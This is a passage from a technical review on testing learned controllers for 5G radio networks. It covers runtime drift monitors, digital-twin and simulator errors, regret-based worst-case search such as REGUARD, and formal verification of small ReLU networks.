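When false alarms cluster, requiring one more alarm before switching only halves the number of needless switches and delays every justified switch by at least 0.1 seconds. In the earlier queue example, no switching threshold works once the total delay exceeds 0.45 seconds. Engineers should measure how false alarms cluster in recorded network data before they choose a rule.

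CUSUM offers a better trade-off, at least in theory. Darabi and colleagues prove that the average number of readings between false alarms is at least

$$e^{\omega h}$$

where $\omega$ depends on how much the errors fluctuate. In the example above, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 3, $\omega$ is $4/3^2$, or 0.44. A threshold of 18 then guarantees an average of about 3,000 readings between false alarms, which is five minutes in a 100 ms loop. Doubling the threshold to 36 raises this to 8.9 million readings, or ten days. The time to detect the shift from 10 to 16 only doubles, from about half a second to one second.

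The proof assumes that readings are independent and that extreme errors are rare. In simulations, the basic threshold met its false-alarm target in 113 of 135 test settings. In the worst setting, false alarms were five times as frequent as intended. Most of the failures occurred with strong signals, where the neural network occasionally made much larger errors than the formula allows for. A threshold that accounted for these large errors and was calibrated on 200 windows of normal data instead of 100 met the target in all 135 settings.

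Those targets were modest, however. They allowed one false alarm per 50 to 200 windows, or one every 0.5 to 2 seconds, since each window covers 20 transmission slots (10 ms). The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the method can achieve one false alarm a week, which depends on errors far too rare to measure in a few hundred windows. Each window also simulated a phone in a new place, so the readings were more independent than those from a stationary phone.

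### Missed and false alarms in experiments

The same simulations compared three ways to detect a shift. The system under test was a neural network in the receiver that estimates the radio channel and does not control network settings. The researchers varied echo length, phone speed, correlation between antennas and signal strength across ten radio environments. They tuned every monitor to a 5 percent false-alarm rate in one familiar environment.

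A window counted as harmful if the network's error was at least 1.5 times its error in the familiar environment, and as benign if it was at most 1.2 times that error.

| What the monitor compares | Harmful windows missed | Benign windows with an alarm | Benign windows with an alarm, averaging over five windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates with hidden pilots | 18% | 9% | 8% |
| The network's internal activity with normal activity | 42% | 34% | 60% |
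| Inputs with normal inputs | 62% | 31% | 53% |

Averaging over five windows cut the error monitor's missed alarms to 4 percent, but it increased the other two monitors' false alarms because they were responding to real but harmless differences. In one environment that was new to the network, the network's accuracy was about normal, yet the activity monitor raised an alarm in 59 percent of windows. In a familiar type of environment with longer echoes, the error rose sharply, but the input monitor detected the change only 13 percent of the time.

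In longer runs with changing conditions, a CUSUM test detected most harmful changes within 2 to 36 windows, or 20 to 360 ms. It did not reliably detect a change to strongly correlated antennas.

An error monitor can be accurate and still measure an error that is a poor guide to whether data gets through. When the software used the hidden-pilot score to choose between the neural network and a conventional estimator, the average channel error fell, but 33 to 39 percent of data blocks failed in one test schedule, compared with 16 to 17 percent with the conventional estimator alone. More than half of the neural network's error lay along the direction that matters most to the receiver, compared with 9 percent for the conventional method. Scoring only the error in that direction reduced failures to 19 to 20 percent, still no better than using the conventional estimator alone. For a network controller,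 this means checking the monitor's score against completed calls or late packets before relying on it.

Input monitors remain useful if a false alarm has mild consequences. Basaran and Dressler use two thresholds in VeriRAN. An unfamiliarity score above 0.5 only raises the floor for the low-latency slice, and a score above 1 triggers the fallback. They don't define the score or report its false-alarm rate, but the graded response makes sense for a signal that comes early and is often wrong.

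### Why a confident model can be wrong

A controller's reported confidence doesn't measure how well its training data covered the current situation. Many models produce a probability for each possible action, but that probability only reflects how high the action scored relative to the others.

Suppose a model decides whether a cell should sleep from the number of connected phones, $u$, and that its training data contained between 20 and 60 phones. It has learned

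$$P(\text{sleep}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(40-u)/5}}$$

With 30 phones, the probability is 88 percent. If a fault in the reporting system makes the count zero, the probability rises to 99.97 percent. The model is most confident about a false reading that was absent from its training data, because training fits the curve only between 20 and 60 phones and the formula extends it beyond that range. Large neural networks can behave in the same way, because their internal scores often keep growing as inputs move away from the training data.

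Engineers can calibrate the model's probabilities so that about 90 percent of the predictions made with 90 percent confidence are correct, but the calibration holds only for conditions like those in the calibration data. They can also train several models and treat disagreement among them as a warning. This catches some unfamiliar inputs but misses any error that the models share.

### Little data on emergency traffic

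A service monitor collects data on a class of traffic only when someone uses it. Suppose a cell carries one emergency call a day and a shift in conditions causes 20 percent of such calls to fail. The first failure then takes five days to appear on average, and there is an 11 percent chance that ten calls in a row succeed. Combining data from 100 such cells gives 100 calls a day, but if only one cell has the problem, the combined failure rate rises by 0.2 percentage points.

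Small counts also cause false alarms. The operating envelope in the earlier example ended when emergency calls reached three times their usual number. An area that normally has one call an hour will have three or more in about 8 percent of hours by chance, or roughly twice a day. In an area that normally has 20 calls an hour, 60 would almost never occur by chance. The limit should therefore depend on how unlikely a count is, not on a fixed ratio.

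The Mahalanobis distance has a worse problem with rare events. If a cell averages one emergency call a day and the monitor counts calls per minute, a single call is 38 standard deviations above the average. The monitor would trigger a fallback on every emergency call. Emergency calls need a separate test, based on counts over a longer period or a larger area.

Ordinary voice calls in the same cell provide more data than emergency calls, and they reveal problems that affect both, such as lost coverage. They did not reveal the Optus fault because it left ordinary calls working. Push-to-talk provides more data per user, since an active speaker sends about 50 packets a second, but 500 packets from one radio in a stairwell mostly reflect conditions in that stairwell.

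Automated test calls fill part of the gap. With one every 15 minutes, a fault that blocks 20 percent of emergency calls would block its first test call after 75 minutes on average, instead of five days. Test calls from fixed equipment can't cover every street, so the operator also needs measurements from users' phones. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) proves that a monitor's guarantee fails when too many of its measurements may be corrupt, so some must come from trusted sources.

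## Stress testing under conditions the controller has not seen

Runtime monitors reveal problems after a controller has gone live. Before that, engineers can test it under conditions absent from its training. Most of this testing uses a simulated network, because engineers can't cut power to half a city's base stations to see how the controller responds.

### From replayed traces to laboratory radios

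| Environment | What it reproduces | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed trace | Conditions recorded on a real network | The recording doesn't react to the controller |
| Simulator | Users and cells that react to the controller | Simplified schedulers, missing overheads |
| Digital twin | One particular site or network | Wrong materials, outdated assumptions |
| Laboratory radios | Real hardware and timing | Few devices, one building |

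Replaying recorded traffic to test a controller relies on what *CausalSim* (2022) calls the exogenous trace assumption, which is that the recording would have been the same whatever the controller did. This is false for a controller that puts cells to sleep, because loads recorded while a cell was awake don't show where its users go when it is asleep.

*CellTwin* (Wan, Xie and Jamieson, 2026) measured the resulting error on a live T-Mobile 5G network. In one test, a video stream shared a cell with one large download. The recording tool floods the connection to find its capacity, so during recording the base station split the capacity evenly between the tool and the download. On replay, the video player received that half and selected 4K quality. On the live network, the video's queue was mostly empty, so the base station gave most of the capacity to the download and the player selected a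 much lower quality. In a second test, a rate-control algorithm called Copa reached 15 megabits a second live and about four times as much on replay.

Simulators react to a controller's decisions, but often too simply. Wan and colleagues gave the widely used simulator ns-3 the same radio settings as the T-Mobile network, and it still did not reproduce the network's real delays and throughput. They attribute this to its textbook scheduler, since commercial schedulers are proprietary. Ebrahimi Dorcheh, Seyfi and colleagues (2026) point out in *MORPH* that simulators that model only the radio signal also omit retransmissions, signalling and processor load. They added these effects by running a complete software base station, but had to activate phones one at a time because the processor could not keep up. Their measurements therefore include no competition between users, which is the main thing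 a slice controller has to manage.

Lu and colleagues define the cost of such errors as the sim-to-real gap. If $\pi^*_{\text{sim}}$ is the best policy in the simulator and $\pi^*_{\text{real}}$ the best on the real network, the gap is

$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi^*_{\text{real}}) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi^*_{\text{sim}})$$

where $J_{\text{real}}$ is the expected reward on the real network. Nobody knows the best real policy, so in practice engineers compare against the strongest alternative they have.

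A digital twin narrows the gap by copying one particular network. Costa, Zhou and Granelli (2025), in *A Network Digital Twin of a 5G Private Network*, report high accuracy for a twin of a 5G network in a laboratory. However, Rauf, Sanyal and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying System Level KPI Deviations of Sionna RT*, found large errors in parts of a room of about 19 square metres. They modelled the room, including its furniture, and compared predicted with measured radio channels at 20 positions. The errors were large near cupboards whose wood was thinner than the model assumed, and under a table with metal legs. A twin of a city leaves out objects as small as table legs, and after an earthquake it will also show some walls in the wrong place.

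Saeizadeh, Feraudo and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, tested how such errors affect control decisions. They put two phones on one floor of a university building, each in its own slice, and offered each 50 megabits a second of traffic. For the phone in direct view of the antenna, the twin's throughput was within 1.5 percent of the real throughput. This match is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because both values were close to the 50 megabits offered, and the real link or the twin's might have been able to carry more. For the phone behind a conference room, the twin's throughput was 36.5 percent too low.

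The software then had to keep the slices below 25 and 10 megabits a second. It lowered each slice's share of radio blocks in the twin until the twin met the cap, then applied that share to the real network. The phone in direct view needed one change on the real network, but the other needed four (65, 35, 25 and finally 20 percent), so real users would have experienced much of the trial and error that was meant to happen in the twin. A new search also began only when the twin exceeded the cap, so a violation that occurred only on the real network might have gone uncorrected. An emergency slice needs a minimum throughput instead of a cap, so the dangerous error is an overestimate of throughput in the twin, which would lead the software to assign too small a share.

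Ruah, Sifaou and colleagues (2025), in *How to Bridge the Sim-to-Real Gap in Digital Twin-Aided Telecommunication Networks*, review two ways to handle a digital twin's errors: calibrating the twin with real measurements, and using training methods that allow for the remaining error. CellTwin goes further by learning the commercial scheduler's behaviour from measurements. For video calls, its error in the chosen data rate was 23 percent, compared with more than 55 percent for replay. But it learned from 237 two-minute sessions on one operator's network, with at most four phones under the researchers' control. CellTwin is itself a trained model, and its training data did not cover disaster conditions.

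Testing with real radios avoids the errors that come from modelling the hardware. Colosseum, which *Design and Evaluation of Next-Generation Cellular Networks* (2026) describes as the world's largest wireless emulator with hardware in the loop, connects real radios through an emulated channel. Such test beds can't reproduce the load from the tens of thousands of phones that would redial after an earthquake, and they have faults of their own. When Saeizadeh and colleagues ran eight software phones with traffic in both directions, only two of five starts met their criteria. Synchronisation also failed with the channel emulator bypassed, and they did not find the cause. Testers should therefore run the conventional logic on the same equipment, because if both controllers fail, the equipment is a likely cause.

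Readers of test reports should check what "live" means, because a "live" network may be simulated. In *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026), the live network and its twin are the same simulation with different assumptions about neighbouring cells' transmit power. This setup isolates the effect of one known error but doesn't show how many errors a real twin has. A review of the field, *From Data to Deployment* (2026), classifies a radio test bed with emulated conditions as a hybrid and does not count it as live-network evidence.

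### Holding out whole cities, seasons and events

Machine learning teams usually test a model on a random sample of their data that they kept out of training. This test is too easy for a network controller, because neighboring measurements are so similar. If the sample contains a measurement from one cell at 18:05 on a Tuesday, the training data probably contains those from 18:04 and 18:06, with almost the same load.

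A controller that passes tests on one type of network can fail on another. In *GENET*, Xia, Zhou and colleagues (2022) trained a congestion controller, software that decides how fast a sender transmits data. When trained on recordings from cellular networks, it performed worse on wired networks than BBR, a conventional algorithm from Google. It also performed worse than BBR on cellular networks when trained on wired ones.

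An operator with two years of data from ten cities could instead hold out complete blocks:

| Test data | What a drop in performance reveals |
|---|---|
| Random minutes from the training cities | Ordinary overfitting |
| The same cities in a winter left out of training | Dependence on season or on last year's traffic |
| Two cities left out of training | Dependence on one street plan or site layout |
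| Every stadium event, in all cities | Inability to handle an unfamiliar kind of crowd |
| A stadium event in a left-out city | Failures that appear only in combination |

Holding out an event type requires labels. One study in *From Data to Deployment* collected football schedules automatically to forecast traffic peaks in Milan and Rome, and similar schedules would let engineers remove every match day from the training data.

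Information can leak between training and test data in several ways. Cells on either side of the boundary between training and test areas share users and interference, so engineers should discard a strip of cells along it. They should calculate averages and alarm thresholds from the training data alone. They also need data from at least one city that nobody looks at until the final version is ready, because a team that adjusts the controller after each test gradually fits it to the test city.

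A large test set can also mislead. Five million readings from two left-out cities describe those two cities well, but they provide only two examples of how cities differ. It helps to rotate the split by training ten versions of the controller, each with a different city left out, and reporting the worst result along with the average.

### Injecting faults

Recordings contain few disasters, so testers have to create them. The details decide whether the test is realistic:

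| Fault | A weak test | A better test |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sites | Remove one site at random | Remove every site that shares a power line or fibre route |
| Missing reports | Delete random reports | Also delay them, freeze them and replace them with zeros, starting with the busiest cells |
| Call surge after an earthquake | Multiply the recorded calls | Simulate callers who redial when a call fails |

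Redialling makes a large difference. Let $N$ be the number of new callers per minute, $C$ the number of calls the network can complete, and $r$ the share of failed attempts that people repeat. Once the load has settled, the number of attempts per minute is

$$A = N + r(A - C), \qquad \text{so} \qquad A = \frac{N - rC}{1 - r}$$

If 1,000 new callers a minute try to use a network that can connect 400 calls a minute, and callers redial after 80 percent of failed attempts, the network receives 3,400 attempts a minute. A test that injected only 1,000 attempts a minute would underestimate the signalling load by a factor of more than three. The measured success rate also depends on whether the test counts attempts or callers, because about 12 percent of attempts succeed but 40 percent of callers eventually get through.

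An earthquake causes all three faults, and they develop over time. A test script might start with the surge and the loss of two fibre routes, move the remaining sites to battery power, and switch them off in groups some hours later. The test should cover the whole sequence because the controller's early decisions affect how much battery charge and spare capacity remain later.

The conventional logic must be tested under the same faults, because it may not be more robust than the AI controller. Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *CCLab*, corrupted one measurement, the shortest round-trip time, by up to 50 percent in four congestion controllers. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning chose the most damaging errors.

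| Controller | Type | Link capacity used, clean | Link capacity used, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBR | Conventional | 81% | 67% |
| TCP Vegas | Conventional | 71% | 60% |
| Orca | Learned | 81% | 74% |
| Canopy | Learned | 94% | 92% |

For each fault, the test report should give separate results for emergency calls, push-to-talk, medical data and ordinary traffic, alongside the conventional logic's result for each. It should also record whether the runtime monitor raised an alarm and how long the fallback took. Averaging over scenarios hides failures, just as averaging over users does. Xia and colleagues found that learned controllers for video, congestion and load balancing beat conventional rules on average but performed worse in a substantial fraction of test environments.

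Simulation is useful for testing emergency traffic because testers can generate as many emergency calls as they need. They should repeat the scenario many times with a realistic number of calls in each run, because adding 10,000 emergency calls to a single run would create a different scenario.

### Searching for the worst case

Engineers can only write test scripts for faults they think of. If a scenario has 20 steps and the load can be at any of ten levels in each step, there are $10^{20}$ possible sequences, and the harmful ones may look unremarkable. A search program can look for them by generating a scenario, running the controller in it, scoring the result and using the score to choose the next scenario.

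The choice of score determines what the program finds. If it searches for the lowest performance, it will do best by switching off every base station, which would defeat any controller and so reveals nothing about the one being tested. When Chen and colleagues let their adversary set a link's bandwidth freely, the bandwidth jumped from 1 to 96 megabits a second and back in consecutive steps. They then limited how fast it could change on average. Such limits remove absurd scenarios, but a plausible storm can still be too severe for any controller to handle.

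Regret is a better score. It is the gap between the controller and the best known alternative under the same conditions:

$$R(e) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi} J(\pi'; e) - J(\pi; e)$$

Here $e$ is the scenario, $\pi$ is the learned controller, $\Pi$ is a set of alternatives and $J$ is the total reward. In a complete outage every controller scores zero, so the regret is zero and the search moves on to other scenarios.

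The published results of Chen and colleagues show how much this matters. On the bandwidth sequences built to hurt Orca, Orca used 85.5 percent of the available capacity, while a conventional algorithm, TCP Illinois, used 95.8 percent. The regret is about 10 points, so Orca was at fault. On the sequences built to hurt Canopy, Canopy fell to 82.7 percent, but the best conventional algorithm managed only 83.3. Measured against conventional algorithms, the regret is less than one point, and the search had mostly found a difficult link. (These figures ignore delay, which also differed.)

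The same experiment is evidence against assuming that learned controllers are more fragile than conventional ones. Under the most damaging sequences, the two learned controllers lost 7 and 12 points of capacity, while the four conventional ones lost between 17 and 30. An operator who replaced a learned controller with one of those four would not necessarily gain robustness. A regret calculation compares a controller with the best algorithm for each scenario, chosen with hindsight, and that algorithm changes from one scenario to the next.

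A controller can also be compared with its own previous version. *AdvNet* (Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues, 2026) searches for conditions that widen the performance gap between a protocol and a reference the user selects. It found conditions in which the first version of BBR achieved more than five times the throughput of the third. Across 27 protocol implementations, it also exposed two faults in the Linux kernel, one of which makes a connection stop sending until a timer expires. A telecom operator could use the same kind of search to compare the new controller with the old one after every retraining.

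Results vary between runs, so the scenario that appears worst in a long search appears so partly by chance. Ahmed and colleagues therefore reserved some of their test time for rerunning the worst-looking scenarios before choosing one, which improved the outcome by 26 percent.

### REGUARD

The most complete use of regret so far is REGUARD, a system from Princeton University that Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) present in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*. It searches on two levels:

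1. The outer level is a program trained by reinforcement learning. At each step it chooses the next network condition, such as bandwidth or packet loss, within limits that engineers set.
2. The learned controller and a portfolio of alternatives, mostly conventional algorithms, face the same conditions in separate copies of the network. Each copy reacts only to its own controller, which avoids the main flaw of replayed traces.
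3. The inner level picks the alternative that did best in this scenario and calculates the regret.
4. The outer program receives the regret as its reward and learns to propose scenarios that increase it.

Hè and colleagues tested three learned controllers. Pensieve chooses the quality of streamed video, Sage does congestion control, and Park assigns incoming jobs to servers. None of them controls a radio network or handles emergency traffic, so the percentages below can't be transferred to a RAN controller.

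| Controller | Portfolio | Average gap, normal traffic | Average gap found | Removed by rules in one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | A planner that knows the coming bandwidth | 1.09 (log scale) | 4.84 (log scale) | 85% |
| Sage | BBR, Cubic, NewReno | 1.7% | 63.8% | 80% |
| Park | Three simple assignment rules | 0.3% | 43.5% | 79% |

The paper's summary gives a loss of 43 to 64 percent for all three controllers, but those two figures are only for Park and Sage. Pensieve's gap is measured on a logarithmic scale, where one unit means a factor of ten. It is also measured against a reference that is given the bandwidth for the next few pieces of video in advance. No real controller has that information, so part of Pensieve's gap is unavoidable.

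In one scenario with high bandwidth and occasional packet loss, Sage's throughput was 94 percent below BBR's, because Sage treated each loss as a sign of congestion and slowed down sharply. In another, bandwidth dropped from 150 to 5 megabits a second, and Sage took more than nine seconds to regain half of its earlier sending window, compared with 0.05 seconds for BBR. Park sent 76 percent of jobs to one slow server, although at least one fast server was idle at 98 percent of its decisions. On normal workloads that slow server received under 6 percent of jobs, so ordinary testing did little to reveal the problem.

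Hè and colleagues compared REGUARD with four other ways of finding bad scenarios. Indago trains a model to predict failures and searches that model. Genet looks for conditions where the controller performs much worse than a single conventional algorithm. An older method by Gilad and colleagues searches directly for conditions that make the controller perform poorly, and the fourth method picks conditions at random. REGUARD found the largest gaps in all three cases. For Sage and Pensieve, random testing came second, with an average gap of 40.7 percent for Sage. An operator without the resources for a two-level search can therefore learn a lot from random scenarios, provided it scores them by regret.

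REGUARD also uses the winning algorithm to correct the controller. It compares the two at each decision, marks the states in which the controller did worse, and turns them into short rules. One rule makes Sage send faster when packet loss has just surged, delay is still low and the delivery rate has collapsed. When no rule applies, the controller's action goes through unchanged. Each Sage decision takes about half of its 10 ms interval with the rules and 41 percent without them.

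After three rounds of searching and correcting, a new search against the protected Sage found an average gap of only 3.8 percent. The rules also helped in scenarios from other methods, though unevenly. They removed at least 90 percent of Sage's gap on scenarios from Genet and Gilad's method, but only 22 percent of Pensieve's gap on scenarios from Indago.

These rules improve performance in situations like those the search found, but unlike an action filter, they don't enforce stated limits. In a network, the rules should run before the filter. Otherwise, a rule that makes a controller more aggressive could push an action past a limit the filter has already checked.

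### What the search guarantees

Hè and colleagues prove that the scenario $\tilde{e}$ returned by the search satisfies

$$R(\tilde{e}) \ge \max_{e} R(e) - \varepsilon - \delta$$

The term $\varepsilon$ is how far the outer search may have fallen short of its best possible score. The term $\delta$ is how far the chosen alternative may fall short of the best one in the worst scenario. If the search found a gap of 64 points and engineers knew that $\varepsilon$ was at most 5 and $\delta$ at most 3, no scenario within the limits could have a gap above 72.

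Engineers do not know $\varepsilon$, because calculating it would require knowing the true worst case. According to the paper's appendix, the theorem is conditional, and a given learning algorithm may not meet the condition. Without that condition, the search proves only that a failure at least as bad as the one it found exists in the test environment. Ruling out a worse one would take a proof covering every network condition within the limits. The 3.8 percent for the protected Sage is therefore the gap that one more search found, and the true worst-case gap could be much larger.

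Regret also depends on which algorithms are in the portfolio. In the example from CCLab, Canopy's regret was under one point against conventional algorithms. It rises to more than 7 points if the portfolio also includes Orca, which used 90.1 percent of the capacity on the same sequences. With a small portfolio, testers can wrongly blame bad network conditions for a controller's mistake.

For emergency traffic, the operator should measure regret in completed emergency calls instead of delivered data:

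$$R_E(e) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi} S_E(\pi'; e) - S_E(\pi; e)$$

where $S_E$ is the share of emergency callers who get through. Low regret is also no comfort to a caller if every controller fails. Testers should keep a second list of plausible scenarios in which nothing in the portfolio meets the requirement. Better software may not help there, and the operator may need more batteries, another fibre route or an agreement to use a competitor's network.

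### Retraining on the failures

In the tests by Hè and colleagues, adding discovered failures to the training data often made normal performance worse. Depending on the method, retraining increased the gap on normal traffic by up to 24 percent for Pensieve and 81 percent for Park, and multiplied Sage's by about 15. A neural network uses the same weights in every situation, so a change that makes Sage more aggressive under packet loss also changes its behaviour on a healthy link. REGUARD's rules reduced the gap on normal traffic by 19 to 36 percent.

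Other researchers had better results. Chen and colleagues retrained Orca on hostile bandwidth sequences, which raised its use of capacity under such conditions from 85.5 to 91.7 percent and changed its results on normal traffic by less than 1 percent. Xia and colleagues designed Genet, a training method that gradually adds the environments where the controller trails a conventional algorithm the most. Genet improved on ordinary training by 8 to 25 percent across three tasks. The difference may lie in the controllers. Orca's neural network only adjusts a conventional algorithm from time to time, while Sage learned entirely from recorded data. No experiment has separated these explanations, so an operator can't predict which result it will get.

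Before retraining the controller to fix a failure found in simulation, engineers should reproduce the failure on laboratory radios where they can. If the failure comes from an error in the simulator, retraining teaches the controller to handle a problem that the real network doesn't have, and may make it handle normal traffic worse. After retraining, engineers can check each new version by running it through the left-out cities, the fault scripts and the stored tests.

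## Proving properties of the trained network

A formal proof can rule out failures for every input in a stated range, which a search program such as REGUARD cannot do.

Proof matters more as the number of inputs grows. Suppose a controller has 19 inputs and fails only when every one of them is in the top tenth of its range. A random test has a chance of 1 in $10^{19}$ of hitting that region. At a million tests a second, finding the failure would take about 300,000 years on average.

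Proofs are possible because a trained neural network is a fixed formula. Software can analyze it like any other formula, even if it has thousands of terms.

### A small network checked by hand

Many network controllers are neural networks whose neurons, called ReLUs, compute a weighted sum $z$ of their inputs and output $\max(0, z)$. Each neuron is either on (its output is $z$) or off (its output is 0). Fixing the state of every neuron reduces the neural network to one linear formula, so the neural network is a collection of linear pieces, one for each possible combination of states.

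Here is a network with two such neurons. The input $x_1$ is how full the emergency queue is, from 0 (empty) to 1 (full), and $x_2$ is the same for the broadband queue. The output $a_E$ is the emergency slice's share of radio blocks:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; 2x_1 - x_2 - 1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; -x_1 + x_2 + 0.5)$$

$$a_E = 0.5h_1 - 0.5h_2 + 0.3$$

The requirement is a floor of 0.1. Suppose the emergency queue is nearly full, with $x_1$ between 0.8 and 1, and the broadband queue is nearly empty, with $x_2$ between 0 and 0.2. The smallest and largest possible values follow layer by layer:

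| Quantity | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| $2x_1 - x_2 - 1$ | 1.6 − 0.2 − 1 = 0.4 | 2 − 0 − 1 = 1 |
| $h_1$ | 0.4 | 1 |
| $-x_1 + x_2 + 0.5$ | −1 + 0 + 0.5 = −0.5 | −0.8 + 0.2 + 0.5 = −0.1 |
| $h_2$ | 0 | 0 |
| $a_E$ | 0.2 − 0 + 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 0 + 0.3 = 0.8 |

This proves that the share stays between 0.5 and 0.8 for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

Over a wider range, with $x_1$ from 0.5 to 1 and $x_2$ from 0 to 0.5, the same steps give $h_1$ between 0 and 1, $h_2$ between 0 and 0.5, and a share between 0.05 and 0.8. The lower bound is below the floor, which doesn't prove a failure by itself because interval bounds can be too pessimistic. But the network does fail at the point (0.5, 0.5), where both queues are half full. There $h_1$ is 0, $h_2$ is 0.5, and emergency traffic gets a share of 0.05, or 5 percent of the cell.

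The linear pieces also show where the network fails. With $h_1$ off and $h_2$ on, the share is $0.05 + 0.5x_1 - 0.5x_2$, which is below 0.1 whenever $x_1 - x_2$ is below 0.1. The other pieces contain no failures. The failing inputs form a triangle that covers 2 percent of the range, and 100 random tests would all miss it 13 percent of the time.

### Exact solving and bound propagation

For larger networks, software does this work in one of two ways. Exact solving considers the on/off states explicitly. Dethise, Canini and Narodytska, in *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification*, describe each neuron with a yes/no variable $b$ and two non-negative numbers $y$ and $s$:

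$$y - s = z, \qquad b = 1 \Rightarrow s = 0, \qquad b = 0 \Rightarrow y = 0$$

Here $y$ is the neuron's output. If $z$ is −0.5, then $b = 1$ would force $y$ to be −0.5, which isn't allowed. The only solution is $b = 0$, $y = 0$ and $s = 0.5$, so the neuron is off. Engineers add the input ranges and the opposite of the requirement, such as "the share is below 0.1". A mixed-integer solver, a general tool for problems that combine yes/no choices with linear formulas, then searches for values that satisfy all these constraints. Any solution is a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, the requirement holds. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers solve the same problem by logical case analysis.

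The number of cases can double with each neuron, so a network with 64 neurons has up to $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ combinations of states. Solvers can usually rule out most of them early. In the narrow range above, both neurons had a fixed state, which left a single linear piece. But Landers and Doryab point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification* (2023) that complete verification of such networks is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network.

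Bound propagation, the method used in the table above, is fast and sound, so whatever it proves is true. It is not complete, because it can fail to prove a true property. Suppose the small network's output were changed to $0.5h_1 + 0.5h_2 + 0.3$, and engineers wanted to prove that the share never exceeds 1. Over the wider range, interval bounds give a maximum of 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.3 = 1.05, although the true maximum is 0.8. The bound is too high because it combines the maximum of $h_1$, which is 1 and occurs only at (1, 0), with the maximum of $h_2$, which is 0.5 and occurs only at (0.5, 0.5).

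Splitting the range of $x_1$ solves this. The bound is 0.8 for $x_1$ up to 0.75 and 0.925 for $x_1$ above 0.75. Both are below 1, which completes the proof. Repeated splitting is called branch and bound. Alpha-Beta-CROWN, the tool that won the field's annual competition in July 2026, combines branch and bound with tighter bounds that keep some of the relations between neurons. It runs the calculation on graphics processors.

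These proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but a base station rounds every number. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems this causes. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that violated a requirement only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules check each counterexample in one fixed software environment, but a borderline case could still get a different verdict in another. Engineers can allow for rounding by proving a slightly stricter requirement, such as a floor of 0.101 instead of 0.1. They also need to verify the version that will run, because compressing a model to fit the base station's hardware changes its weights.

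### What early proofs found

In *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*, Kazak, Barrett and colleagues (2019) introduced Verily, which they describe as the first formal verification tool for deep reinforcement learning. They checked three controllers: DeepRM, which schedules computing jobs; Pensieve, the video controller that also appeared in the REGUARD tests; and Custard, which does congestion control.

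DeepRM met one of four requirements. When all resources were free and one large job was waiting, it always scheduled the job. But it could try to start a job when no processor or memory was free, and it could leave five small jobs waiting when half the resources were idle. Each verification query took a few seconds.

Pensieve failed both of its requirements. With a well-filled buffer, fast downloads and one piece of video left, it should have chosen the highest quality, yet in 55 of the counterexamples it chose the lowest. The solver could not handle the constraint that download time multiplied by throughput must equal the size of the downloaded piece, because that relation isn't linear. Kazak and colleagues therefore ran 160 queries for each requirement, each with fixed download times, which was enough to find failures but would not have been enough to prove that there were none.

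For Custard, Kazak and colleagues looked for a state in which the controller would stay at a low sending rate forever on an otherwise empty link, and proved that none existed within the limits they set. However, the solver did not support Custard's type of neuron, so they trained a similar neural network with ReLUs and verified that one. The proof doesn't carry over to the original, even though the two networks earned similar rewards. They also caution that some of these systems have hand-written rules that override the neural network, so a fault in the network doesn't always make the whole system faulty.

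Two years later, Dethise and colleagues measured how much Pensieve's inputs would have to change to alter a decision. In a clear-cut situation, changes smaller than about 8 percent of each input's range could not alter it. In an ambiguous situation, the threshold was about 4 percent. The calculations took 21 and 16 seconds, respectively, for a network of around 110,000 parameters.

They also checked what happens when an input is missing, by letting it take any allowed value. The sizes of the next pieces of video never changed the decision in either situation, but past throughput could. For download times in the clear-cut situation, the solver reached no answer within an hour. When only the four most recent values could vary, it proved in about seven seconds that the decision would stay the same. An operator could use the same check to find which missing cell reports could change a sleep controller's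 decision, and trigger a fallback only for those.

Earlier researchers had noticed that Pensieve almost never selected one of its six bitrates, 1,200 kilobits a second. Dethise and colleagues proved that this bitrate is never the top choice when the last four throughput measurements are all 1,200, whatever the other inputs are. In their introduction they state the claim for all inputs, but the proof they describe covers only this case.

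Proofs can also show whether a counterexample is an isolated error or part of a pattern. In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) re-examined DeepRM with a newer tool, whiRL 2.0. They proved that whenever DeepRM's queue is full of identical jobs, the network ranks starting the second job above waiting, however busy the machines are. Its attempts to start jobs on a full system were therefore systematic, not rare errors at the edge of the training data.

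The same researchers trained several copies of Aurora, another congestion controller, on the same data until all earned about the same reward, but the copies had learned different rules. Some reliably reduced the sending rate as long as past congestion measurements stayed within a factor of two of each other, while for others the absolute level of congestion mattered. Comparing only average rewards would not have revealed this difference.

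### Comparing decisions across ranges of states

Most of these checks fix part of the situation and the action that should follow. This works when the right action is obvious, as it is for a scheduler with no free machines, but nobody can write down the correct slice share for every state of a cell. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, avoid the problem by comparing two decisions of the same controller. They call the result a symbolic property:

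$$\forall x \in X,\; l_i \le s_i \le u_i: \quad f\big(\pi(x),\, \pi(x+s)\big) \le d$$

For every state $x$ in the range $X$ and every allowed change $s$ to the inputs, the controller's actions with and without the change may differ by at most $d$, as measured by $f$. The study covers two properties of this kind, robustness and monotonicity. Robustness means that a small change in any input must not cause a large change in the action. Monotonicity means that the action must not move in the wrong direction. For instance, a slice should not lose much capacity when its users' signal gets weaker.

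Their software, diffRL, checks a property in three steps:

1. It joins two copies of the network, with the second copy's inputs equal to the first copy's plus $s$.
2. It lists every pair of actions that would violate the property, such as 9 blocks from one copy and 1 from the other.
3. For each pair, it asks a solver whether any allowed inputs could produce those two actions.

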